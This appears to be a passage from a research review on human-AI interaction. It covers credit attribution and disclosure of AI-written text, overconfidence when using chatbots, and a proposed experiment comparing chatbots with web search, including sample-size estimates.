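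A record of how something was made may not settle who deserves credit for it. *Who Shaped What?* (2026) reports that reviewing the history of an image sometimes reminded people of choices they had forgotten, but did not always change how they judged their contribution. Within one edited area, people could credit some decisions to themselves and others to the AI.

People who remember that a text came from AI may still not disclose it. Zindulka and colleagues cite work by Fiona Draxler and others in which people felt little ownership of AI-written text but still did not name the AI as its author. A log of AI use that readers can see would address both forgetting the source and failing to disclose it, but it would reduce the writer's privacy.

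### Judging the answers

The measures above do little to help a user decide which of a chatbot's answers to doubt. Showing the model's own uncertainty does this more directly. In the car-choosing experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, colour-coded confidence helped people avoid a wrong answer, though under favourable conditions. Keeping a search engine open beside the chatbot may also help, since the Chinese vocational students who had both tools checked the most claims.

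In Fernandes and colleagues' research, paying people a small bonus for judging their scores accurately did not reduce their overconfidence. The bonus gave them a reason to be accurate but no information about which answers were wrong.

In the same research, people who reported greater AI literacy overestimated their scores slightly more, though the correlation was weak. Teaching people about the task may help more, since participants in Mattes and Pieschl's experiment became less overconfident after seeing how raters would mark their explanations.

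### Do the benefits last, and do they apply to web search?

The planning trial provides the best evidence that a benefit lasts after the measure ends, but the second brief followed the first in the same session. People who had used the panels also wrote clearer prompts for the second brief, scoring 14.4 out of 39 compared with 11.1 for the others. This suggests that they had learned something about directing the AI, though the trial didn't test whether the improvement would last a week.

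In the fractions experiment, people who had received the notes did slightly better on a test they took without the notes or the assistant. The test measured what they had learned in one short session, so it could not show whether they would ask for fewer full answers the next time they had a chatbot. Eleftheriou and colleagues tested understanding only straight after each task.

None of these three experiments had a group that used ordinary web search. Ward tested trying first with search engines, as did Flanagin and Lew, but their experiments had no chatbot group. Nobody can yet say whether people judge themselves more accurately after using a chatbot with planning panels or feedback than after using a list of links.

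Researchers could randomly assign people to a chatbot or a search engine and have half of each group write their own answers before using the tool. Everyone would then predict their score on a later test and take it without help. If writing first improved the predictions equally in both groups, it would be correcting a general tendency to overrate oneself, but if it helped chatbot users more, it would be correcting overconfidence that chatbots add.

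Telling those two results apart would take a large experiment. A study needs about 350 people in total for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups. It needs about 1,400 for the same chance of detecting a difference of that size between the measure's effect on chatbot users and its effect on searchers.
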